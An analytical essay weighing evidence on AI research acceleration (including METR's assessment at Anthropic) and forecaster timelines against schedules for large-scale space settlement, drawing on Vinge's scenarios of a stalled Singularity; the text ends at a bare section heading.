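The usual argument that superintelligence would soon follow AGI is that better AI would do better AI research, which would produce still better AI, a feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion. A researcher has an idea for a better model, writes the code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. AI systems already write much of the code. If they could do every step as well as a good researcher, a company could run thousands of copies day and night, and its research would be limited by how many chips it had rather than how many people it could hire.

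The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its three main steps are an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, one that outperforms the best AI researchers, and one that is superintelligent. In the scenario, all three arrive in 2027, within months of one another.

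Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about whether such a loop had begun. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

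The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace on that measure since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2.

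These numbers depend heavily on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that handling the benchmarks differently gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster. Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

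Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that details of what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants.

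Anthropic's own measures of the speedup depend on what they count. The document it published with its model Haiku 5.5 reported a speedup of 1.7 times. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the answers were right, the company as a whole would speed up by less. Suppose half of the time spent developing a new model goes to work that becomes 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, stays the same. Development would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time. The company would move only about 1.8 times as fast, and it would have to shorten the other half to go much faster.

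Opinions differ on how far the loop will go. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong, though a company's account of its own plan warrants some skepticism.

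### Reasons to expect a slower pace

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's newer estimate makes that finding look out of date, although 1.3 is still within METR's range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

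A more durable objection is that AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For example, if a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 8 per cent, which brings 6.4 per cent, and so on, these shrinking gains add up to 50 per cent. Improvement then stops unless people add more chips or staff. If 10 per cent brought 12 per cent instead, each gain would be larger than the last.

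This weakens the case for superintelligence within a couple of years, but it is much weaker evidence that large-scale space settlement will come first. Even the weaker feedback loop turned a 10 per cent improvement into a 50 per cent one, and companies are still adding chips and staff. The feedback might also strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. A loop that is not yet self-sustaining in 2026 could easily become self-sustaining long before 2055.

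The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, because real work is messier than a benchmark. He also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. He therefore thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

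Naam is probably right about the level. METR itself found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. His evidence on growth is weaker because it covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Progress on checkable tasks could have doubled at Anthropic while messy work at OpenAI improved slowly.

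In comparing superintelligence with space settlement, the growth rate of AI time horizons matters much more than their current length. If horizons on real work were a twentieth of METR's values, AI would be 4.3 doublings behind, or about 17 months at one doubling every four months. Going from an eight-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings, which is under three years at four months each and eight years at twelve months each. A system with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be superintelligent, but even at the slower rate it would exist in the mid-2030s, when Mars might have its first ten inhabitants at best.

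### What forecasters expect

Metaculus collects forecasts for two versions of AGI. Its "weakly general AI" must pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well on a reading test and on school mathematics, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to the criteria that Matuschak quotes in his notes, a single system must do all of this and be unified enough to explain its own reasoning, for example, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count.

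The harder version is the "first general AI system". Under the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who can send it images and audio and are trying to expose it as an AI. It must also write programs, answer expert questions and direct a robot to assemble a model car. *Forecasting AGI* suggests the robot task is probably the hardest. A system might therefore do all the intellectual work of a human before it met the criteria. It might also meet them while still unable to replace people who work remotely.

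On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the general system. The middle half of the forecasts for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A separate Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created* (2021), covers superintelligence. It is about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and a system that matches or beats the best humans at every task, if necessary by designing robots for the physical ones. In October 2026 the median was 28 months, and the middle half ran from 8 to 117. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for general AI. That order is hard to believe, since a superintelligence could direct the robot. Adding medians ignores the long tails of late dates in both forecasts, so 2030 is too early to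 represent these forecasters' views. Adding the upper quartiles gives 2039.

Large-scale space settlement has a chance of coming first only if superintelligence arrives very late. In July 2025 forecasters gave a 12 per cent probability that the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence would last more than fifty years. If they are right, there is about that chance that superintelligence would arrive after the late 2070s or never, even if weakly general AI arrives next year.

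The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts is more cautious. It also uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In 2026 the panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. These figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance that it will not arrive this century. People sometimes quote 2050 alone, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is.

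AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap shows how much the wording affects the answers. It also matters for the comparison with space settlement, because 2047 is before the early date for settlement and 2116 is after the more reasonable one.

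In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. That is much slower than in *AI 2027*, where this step takes months. A gap of thirty years after 2047 would put superintelligence in 2077, later than the fastest settlement schedule but well before 2110.

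| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | Superintelligence | By the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including control of a robot | Median November 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Median 28 months after weakly general AI |
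| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80 per cent before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 |

The date in *AI 2027* was part of a scenario, not the central forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. By November 2025 he said that AI had advanced somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he expected the main events around 2030. A year later Mowshowitz interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic as showing that research was speeding up several months earlier than in the scenario. Both comparisons could be fair, because the scenario includes many separate predictions.

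### AGI or a landing on Mars

Few forecasts directly address whether AI or space settlement will come first. The closest is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, about whether AGI will arrive before a human walks on Mars. Manifold's *Will there be a crewed mission to Mars before 2040?* listed the chance as 69 per cent in April 2025, and its *Will we get AGI before 2036?* listed the same figure that June.

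The odds of an early Mars landing have since fallen. In April 2025 traders gave a 15 per cent chance that someone would walk on Mars before 2032. By March 2026 the price in Manifold's *Will a human walk on Mars before 2032?* was 4 per cent. If opinion about AI had stayed the same, that fall would have raised the chance of AGI coming first, but traders' current view of AI is harder to judge. In April 2026 traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* gave a 29 per cent chance of a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.

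In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* listed a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2035 and a 32 per cent chance of a human on Mars by the same date. These prediction markets are small, and some of their probabilities are inconsistent. Traders gave a 54 per cent chance of a walk on Mars before 2038 but a 50 per cent chance of one before 2039. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because anyone who walks on Mars before 2038 has also done so before 2039.

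A landing is also much easier than large-scale settlement. Four astronauts could spend a month on Mars with food, air and spare parts from Earth and then go home, without growing crops, raising children or making computer chips. On the more plausible schedule for settlement, a million people would not live on Mars until about seventy years after the first ten arrived. Any AI that arrives before the first landing also arrives before the millionth settler, so if AGI has a 69 per cent chance of preceding a landing, its chance of preceding large-scale settlement must be higher. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, though its chance of preceding a landing would be lower.

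### How good past forecasts were

Researchers have predicted human-level AI too early since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, and they still cannot. Vinge claimed in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that wider range has not quite ended.

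Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of AI for a 2012 paper and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people, but they may have retired by the time the date arrives.

More recently, forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at prediction, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9 per cent and the superforecasters about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI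 and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who follow AI research closely have made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to pass specific tests later than it did, and expected machines that can do everything too soon. METR finds a similar difference between tasks whose results can be checked and tasks that need judgement. This pattern is a reason to distrust any date for superintelligence based on benchmarks alone.

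Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shifted by years within months, in both directions, so they are a poor guide to the exact year. In early 2021, forecasters expected AGI between 2035 and 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Two years later, a forum post was titled *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, and the date for weak AGI has since passed. In February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026, then moved more than two years earlier over four months.

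The exact year superintelligence arrives matters little if it is expected long before large-scale space settlement. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took about four times as long to come true as they had expected. If superintelligence took four times as long as the early estimate of January 2030 implies, it would arrive around 2040, before Mars could have more than a small base. If AGI took four times as long as the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 implies, it would arrive around 2120, after a settlement programme that reached a million people in 2110.

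## What kind of stall would leave settlement to humans

On the more plausible schedule, a million people will not live beyond Earth until about 2110. If humans are to plan and govern that expansion before superintelligence exists, something has to keep superintelligence from arriving for more than eighty years. Vinge (2007), who did much to spread the idea of the Singularity, was also one of the few people to describe in detail how it might fail to happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, he still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. But because nobody can plan for what follows it, he thought planning more than fifty years ahead would be useful mainly if it never happened.

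### The Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's explanation for a failed Singularity, people never work out how to write the software. Computers keep getting faster for a while, but programmers cannot turn the extra speed into intelligence.

Writing software therefore remains a job for human engineers. Projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, and some have to be abandoned. Attempts to automate whole systems cause larger failures than people could cause by hand. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas a human controller might let two collide.

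Customers then lose interest in faster computers because nobody can make good use of them. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law (the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years) fails even though no physical limit has been reached. Materials research slows too, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit. They don't have strong AI or the inventions that depend on it, such as machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity was.

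He had tried out the idea two years earlier. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, proposed a rule for how software might fall behind, which he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law. The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

E = k log₂ H

Each doubling of H adds the same amount, k, to E. Twenty doublings would make the hardware about a million times as powerful but add only 20k to E. Since each step takes twice as much computing power as the one before, buyers might eventually decide that the next one is not worth the money.

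Whether AI has followed this rule depends on the measure of effectiveness. Epoch AI's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024, while the computing power behind the best models has multiplied, which looks logarithmic. METR's time horizons have doubled repeatedly, which is inconsistent with the rule if task length is the right measure. Customers pay for finished work, so task length is probably the better guide to whether they will keep buying.

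### The symptoms in 2026

Very little of what Vinge described has happened. AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, and the longest tasks they can complete now take skilled humans at least 16 hours. SpaceX's pre-IPO filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a platform called Macrohard, with which SpaceX and Tesla hope to create a software company that AI operates entirely. Macrohard may never work as they hope, but AI already does more software engineering than it did in 2007.

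In his 2005 talk, Vinge also listed signs that software was approaching the Singularity. Programming would become more like teaching, researchers would borrow from biology with methods such as neural networks, and programs would waste far more computing power than even the most wasteful programs of 2005. Large language models fit all three.

The Long Now Foundation's summary of the 2007 talk lists some of the failed projects Vinge had in mind, at the FBI, at the United States tax authority and in air traffic control. The FBI abandoned a case-management system in 2005 after spending about $170 million. Governments still abandon large software projects, but Vinge's symptom of a stall was that failures would get worse as hardware became more powerful. Training large AI models, the most ambitious attempt to use that power, has worked better than many forecasters expected.

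Large automatic systems sometimes fail in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The airlines kept using computers afterwards. SpaceX's Starlink satellites face a version of Vinge's aircraft problem. In 2025 they made more than 1,000 automated manoeuvres a day to avoid collisions.

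Demand for hardware has moved furthest from Vinge's scenario. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital investments in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals what the company actually is* that most of the second sum went on Nvidia's AI chips. SpaceX is worried about a chip shortage and has started a project with Tesla and Intel to make its own. This demand could still collapse, because the AI division lost $2.5 billion on its operations in those three months and depends on investors' patience.

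Chips also continue to improve. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced ones, began mass production of a new generation at the end of 2025. Between its two previous generations, the memory cells inside processors almost stopped shrinking while the logic circuits around them kept shrinking. Vinge had expected the opposite order, with simple, regular structures like memory stagnating last.

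Strong AI and molecular assemblers still do not exist, as in the scenario, but that would also be true in the last few years before a Singularity.

### Three futures without a Singularity

Vinge imagined three ways history might go after the Age of Failed Dreams. He called the bleakest "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the nuclear strategy of the Cold War. In it, environmental stress that a Singularity might have relieved drives countries back into nuclear confrontation. A brief nuclear war sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and humanity gradually dies out.

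In "The Golden Age", population settles peacefully at around three billion and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Education and communication make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Vinge wanted research on longevity in this future, because people who expected to be alive in five hundred years would have a personal reason to care about what happened by then.

"The Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. Its heroes are archaeologists and programmers who find useful tools in ancient software. Vinge thought this was the most probable of the three scenarios.

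A stall helps settlement only if it stops AI progress and leaves the rest of the economy working well for most of a century. Only the Golden Age meets this condition. A nuclear war would stop AI research but also destroy the industry that builds rockets. In the Wheel of Time, people might settle Mars, but an outpost that still needed supplies from Earth would not survive Earth's next collapse.

Vinge nevertheless thought self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival, partly because people could learn from them. Nobody knows how dangerous nuclear deterrence is, or how well civilisation could recover from a disaster, because there has been only one civilisation to observe. He compared this to trying to work out from a single life which foods cause heart disease. The Framingham study can offer guidance on that question because it has followed thousands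 of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. Hundreds of settlements with separate histories, sharing their experience by radio over centuries, could offer similar guidance about civilisations.

To people who objected that there was nowhere else to live, he replied that asteroid civilisations might become richer than planetary ones, and that even slow ships could eventually reach the stars. He saw more merit in the worry that having cheap access to space is close to having a weapon of mass destruction, but he hoped the short-term risk was small and expected people to be much safer in the long run.

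Of the obstacles, Vinge cared most about the price of launch, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. He wanted the public to reject any big human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut this price at least tenfold. Among other things, he suggested that governments promise business to whoever could offer a low enough price. NASA did something similar in 2008, agreeing to pay SpaceX $1.6 billion for twelve cargo flights to the space station. Falcon 9, at about $2,700 per kilogram, does not reach Vinge's target. With Starship, SpaceX aims to cut costs by 99 per cent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would bring them to about $185.

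Vinge expected space settlement to matter in a world with superhuman minds too, but thought nobody could imagine how. He did not offer it as a way to escape the Singularity.

### Four conditions

Vinge's scenario suggests what a stall would have to be like for humans to build and govern large-scale settlements before superintelligence arrives.

1. AI stops improving before it can run the expansion itself.
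2. The stall lasts until people have built the settlements.
3. It covers every country and company capable of developing superintelligence.
4. When it ends, AI does not catch up quickly.

AI would have to stall well short of superintelligence to leave settlement to humans. An AGI that designs towns, schedules cargo and settles disputes as well as a skilled human, at a fraction of the price, could run an expansion without being brilliant at anything. Humans might keep such a system as an adviser, but they would be tempted to let it decide for as long as the stall lasted.

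The stall would have to last 29 years if large-scale settlement came at the early date of 2055, or 84 years if it came at the more plausible date of 2110. If Mars grew only as fast as the British colonies in North America did, the stall would have to last more than two centuries.

Vinge's stall covers everyone because nobody can write the software, so there is no need to persuade or monitor governments. A voluntary stall has to include every capable developer, because a superintelligence in one country could take over the expansion into space.

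The length of the stall and the speed of the catch-up belong together. If the stall begins in year B and lasts T years, and superintelligence takes another C years after it ends, then superintelligence arrives in B + T + C. Settlement comes first if that sum is later than D, the year people complete large-scale settlement:

B + T + C > D

Suppose the stall begins in 2028 and lasts 50 years. If the catch-up then takes 2 years, superintelligence arrives in 2080, 30 years before a settlement programme that finishes in 2110. The catch-up would have to take more than 32 years for settlement to come first. Even if settlement finished first, a fast catch-up could leave humans with only a few years in charge.

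AI would catch up quickly if what it needed had accumulated during the stall. Vinge quotes Edelson's Law, a half-serious remark that the number of important insights nobody is having increases exponentially. If chips and data kept improving for fifty years while one missing idea held AI back, whoever found the idea could immediately run it on far better machines than today's. In the Age of Failed Dreams, hardware stagnates as well, which makes a sudden leap less likely but also leaves engineers on Mars without better computers.

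### Why settlement depends on AI and robots

A stall in AI could also hold back settlement, because settlers need advanced automation themselves. 80,000 Hours doubts that people could settle space widely without the automated engineering that transformative AI would bring. SpaceX has built its plans on the same assumption.

Musk wants autonomous robots to build habitats, install power systems, extract water, and make oxygen and rocket fuel before any crew lands, according to RTTNews (2026). On the Moon, they would also work in factories. Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk told investors in August that robots would make up most of the workforce there. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, also favours robots for this work. He told Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*,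 that human factory workers on the Moon would be "prohibitively expensive and dangerous".

Musk gave no details about these robots. Space.com's *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* presumes that he is counting on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla has built its first production-quality units and plans to start delivering robots to other companies at the end of 2027. The hands are still the hardest part to design. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars but has no such supply for Optimus, so it intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and learn from the results. All of that practice will be on Earth, where an engineer can pick up a robot that falls.

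Mars needs AI more than the Moon does because it is farther from Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a command after 2.6 seconds. Mars is between 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, and the same exchange takes from 6 to about 45 minutes. If a repair had a hundred steps and the operator had to see the result of each before choosing the next, the signals would add just over four minutes to the job on the Moon and about 42 hours on Mars at a typical distance. As Roytburg points out, robots on Mars would have to run on AI that is on Mars too.

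Some of this work needs only simple software. NASA's Perseverance rover already does most of its driving itself, using programs far simpler than a large language model. But a rover that meets something unexpected can stop and wait for instructions, while a robot repairing a leak in an inhabited building may not have time to wait for a reply from Earth, which can take 45 minutes.

SpaceX is also counting on AI for money. It hopes to put data centres in orbit, where satellites would run AI models on nearly constant sunlight and send the results to Earth through Starlink. The company expects to start as early as 2028, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had asked for permission to launch up to a million such satellites. Its filing describes eventually adding 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, which at 100 kilowatts per tonne means a million tonnes of satellites. With 100 tonnes on each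 Starship, that would take 10,000 launches a year. Moving a million people to Mars over twenty years would take between 4,500 and 11,500 launches a year. Customers who paid for orbital data centres would therefore also pay for most of the fleet that settlers need.

Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors that these data centres and its settlements on the Moon and Mars might never make money. Such warnings are routine because American law requires companies to list their risks, but this one is fair, since nobody has run a large data centre in space.

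If AI stalled, customers might not need the satellites. SpaceX claims it could serve a $28.5 trillion market, and AI accounts for $26.5 trillion, or 93 per cent, of that. Those figures are a sales pitch, but they show what the company asked investors to believe in. An early stall could also release money for Mars, because so far AI has consumed SpaceX's money instead of supplying it. In early 2026 the AI division invested seven times as much as the rocket division. Shareholders would have to agree to spend that money on Mars, though, and most would probably prefer something that pays sooner.

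If people kept buying enough of today's AI to justify the satellites, those satellites, built as part of the attempt to settle space, would speed up the eventual catch-up. Launching 100 gigawatts of them a year, each lasting five years, would put 500 gigawatts in orbit. SpaceX's two big data centre sites in and around Memphis together have about one gigawatt. A programmer who finally found Vinge's missing software would have hundreds of times as much computing power to run it on as those two sites provide.

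AI progress therefore has to stop after AI can do the construction but before it could run the expansion. The gap between those two levels might be wide, since laying pipes and governing a city take different skills. Ideally, robots would be excellent at manual work but have no understanding of politics.

AI systems in 2026 have nearly the opposite of the strengths settlers would need. They are good at programming and mathematics and are improving at research, but Tesla is still working on its humanoid robot's hands. If progress in every kind of AI had stopped this autumn, settlers would have very capable software advisers but no robot proven able to build a habitat.

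During a stall, however, engineers could spend decades improving motors, batteries and hands, and collecting the data that robots lack, without bringing AI any closer to superintelligence. Robots might then reach the floor thirty years after general AI stalled. The stall would have to be selective, with current methods no longer improving AI at research and planning but still improving it at physical work. That is possible because AI already has an enormous amount of text to train on but still very little robot experience.

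### Whether simpler machines or human workers could build it

People planned large space settlements long before anyone had useful AI. Gerard O'Neill's *The Colonization of Space* (1974) proposed a first habitat that would house 10,000 people and weigh about half a million tonnes, 98 per cent of it from the Moon. An electromagnetic launcher would throw the material into space, and about 2,000 human workers would assemble the habitat in six years. That is 12,000 worker-years, so each worker would have to assemble about 42 tonnes a year.

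If half the residents of each habitat then built another one, 5,000 people would finish it in 2.4 years. Growing from 10,000 people to a million takes 6.6 doublings, or 16 years at that rate. But in a NASA study that O'Neill helped to lead the following year, a habitat for the same number of people had a mass of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it radiation shielding. At 42 tonnes per worker a year, 5,000 people would need 48 years to build it, and reaching a million inhabitants would take about 320 years.

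The truth could be near the lower figure, because the shielding is mostly loose rock. Launchers and digging machines with little intelligence could move it, leaving the skilled assembly to people. The weak point in O'Neill's plan is the cost of keeping those people alive. In 2021 NASA charged companies $130,000 for an hour of an astronaut's time on the space station, or $260 million for a 2,000-hour working year. Starship might cut that a hundredfold, but a construction worker would still cost $2.6 million a year.

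Robots that people control from Earth avoid most of this expense. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), by the physicist Philip Metzger, then at NASA, and his colleagues, describes how an industry run by such robots might grow. It would need as little as 12 tonnes of machinery, landed on the Moon over about twenty years. The machines would make crude copies of some of their own parts from lunar soil, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster manufacturing, the industry in the paper's model ended with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots.

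People on Earth would operate the robots at first. Running 100,000 robots day and night would take about 420,000 operators working forty-hour weeks. At $50,000 each, they would cost $21 billion a year, a little less than NASA's budget, but the work would not require any AI better than today's.

The most promising way for humans to expand during a stall is therefore probably to live in spinning habitats near Earth rather than on Mars. Operators on Earth would run a lunar industry to supply material for the habitats, with a signal delay of a few seconds at most. The spin would give residents normal gravity. Carbon and nitrogen, which the Moon lacks, would have to come from Earth or from asteroids.

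This answers much of the worry about construction, but independence from Earth is harder to achieve. SpaceX intends to send chips from Earth to its lunar factories, and Metzger's early machines would also use imported electronics. Habitats that rely on such imports remain dependent on Earth, however many people live in them. Metzger and his colleagues expected the industry to become fully autonomous before it spread to the asteroid belt, and an AI that can run and repair an entire industrial economy by itself is close to being able to run the expansion too. If settlers keep AI well below that level, they will need many more people and years to become self-sufficient.

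### The odds that a stall lasts long enough

Suppose a suitable stall has already begun, and that it has a constant chance h of ending in any year. The probability that it lasts T years is then:

P(T) = e^(−hT)

The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured h.

| Yearly chance that the stall ends | Lasts 29 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 61% | 47% |
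| 1.4% | 67% | 50% | 35% |
| 2% | 56% | 37% | 22% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

A stall with a 5 per cent chance of ending each year has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. For it to have an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly chance of ending would have to be about 1.4 per cent. For an even chance of lasting the 84 years to 2110, it would have to be about 0.8 per cent.

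A stall in AI progress would probably make settlement take longer, which leaves more years in which someone might restart AI progress. Suppose settlement would take fifty years with steadily improving robots and seventy-five without them. If the chance of a restart is 5 per cent a year, the chance that the stall lasts until settlement falls from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The number of groups trying to restart progress also matters. If twenty companies and governments work on the problem independently, an overall chance of success of 1.4 per cent a year means each has only about a 0.07 per cent chance a year, or one success every 1,400 years on average. That is a very low rate for skilled, well-funded teams unless the problem is extraordinarily hard.

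The barrier might be a deep one, and the formula doesn't allow for this because it holds h constant. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI has hit a deep barrier, which gives way at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and a 50 per cent chance that it has hit a shallow one, which gives way at 9.5 per cent a year. The average rate is still 5 per cent, but the chance that the stall lasts fifty years rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent, almost all of it from the deep barrier. The chance that it lasts seventy-five years is 34 per cent, so the longer construction time hardly matters. If the chance of a deep barrier is only 10 per cent, and the shallow one gives way at 5.5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting fifty years is 14 per cent.

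Someone who hopes for a human-run expansion should therefore care less about the average length of a stall than about the chance of an obstacle that is very hard to overcome. All these figures also assume that the stall has begun. If that had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, even the generous 39 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent.

### Expecting settlement first without a stall

Someone could reasonably expect settlement to come first even without a stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AGI about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and Musk wants self-sustaining cities on Mars between 2045 and 2055. A reader who accepts both the forecast and Musk's timeline would put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 60 per cent, and the chance of no superintelligence somewhat higher. A million people would then probably live on Mars before superintelligence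 existed.

The conclusion follows from the two dates, but the AI date is among the slower forecasts and the space date is close to the fastest anyone proposes. The other combinations give a different answer.

| | Settlement by 2055 | Settlement by 2110 |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster AI: superintelligence in the 2030s** | Superintelligence first by at least 16 years | Superintelligence first by at least 71 years |
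| **Slower AI: 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 80% by 2100** | Settlement probably first | AGI probably first |

Musk's schedule for building cities needs robots that can build and repair almost anything on a planet where nobody can guide them in real time. If AI progressed so slowly that AGI missed the panel's date of 2050, those robots would probably be late too, and so would the cities. Rockets are a different technology, though, and could advance quickly even if AI didn't. AGI could also be late without delaying the robots, because the institute defines it so demandingly that a few desk jobs that AI still couldn't do could hold it up for decades while robots built cities.

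The uncertainty in the space forecast matters too. If Musk's dates have a 10 per cent chance of being right and are independent of AI, the chance of a self-sustaining city before AGI around 2050 is 10 per cent of 60 per cent, or 6 per cent. Accounting for the robots would lower that figure.

Musk's estimates do not put settlement first either. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes his February estimate that a city on Mars would take "20+ years". In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Both dates may well slip, but the AI date could slip by fifteen years and still come before the earliest date his estimate implies for the city.

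## Whether AI progress could stop for technical or economic reasons

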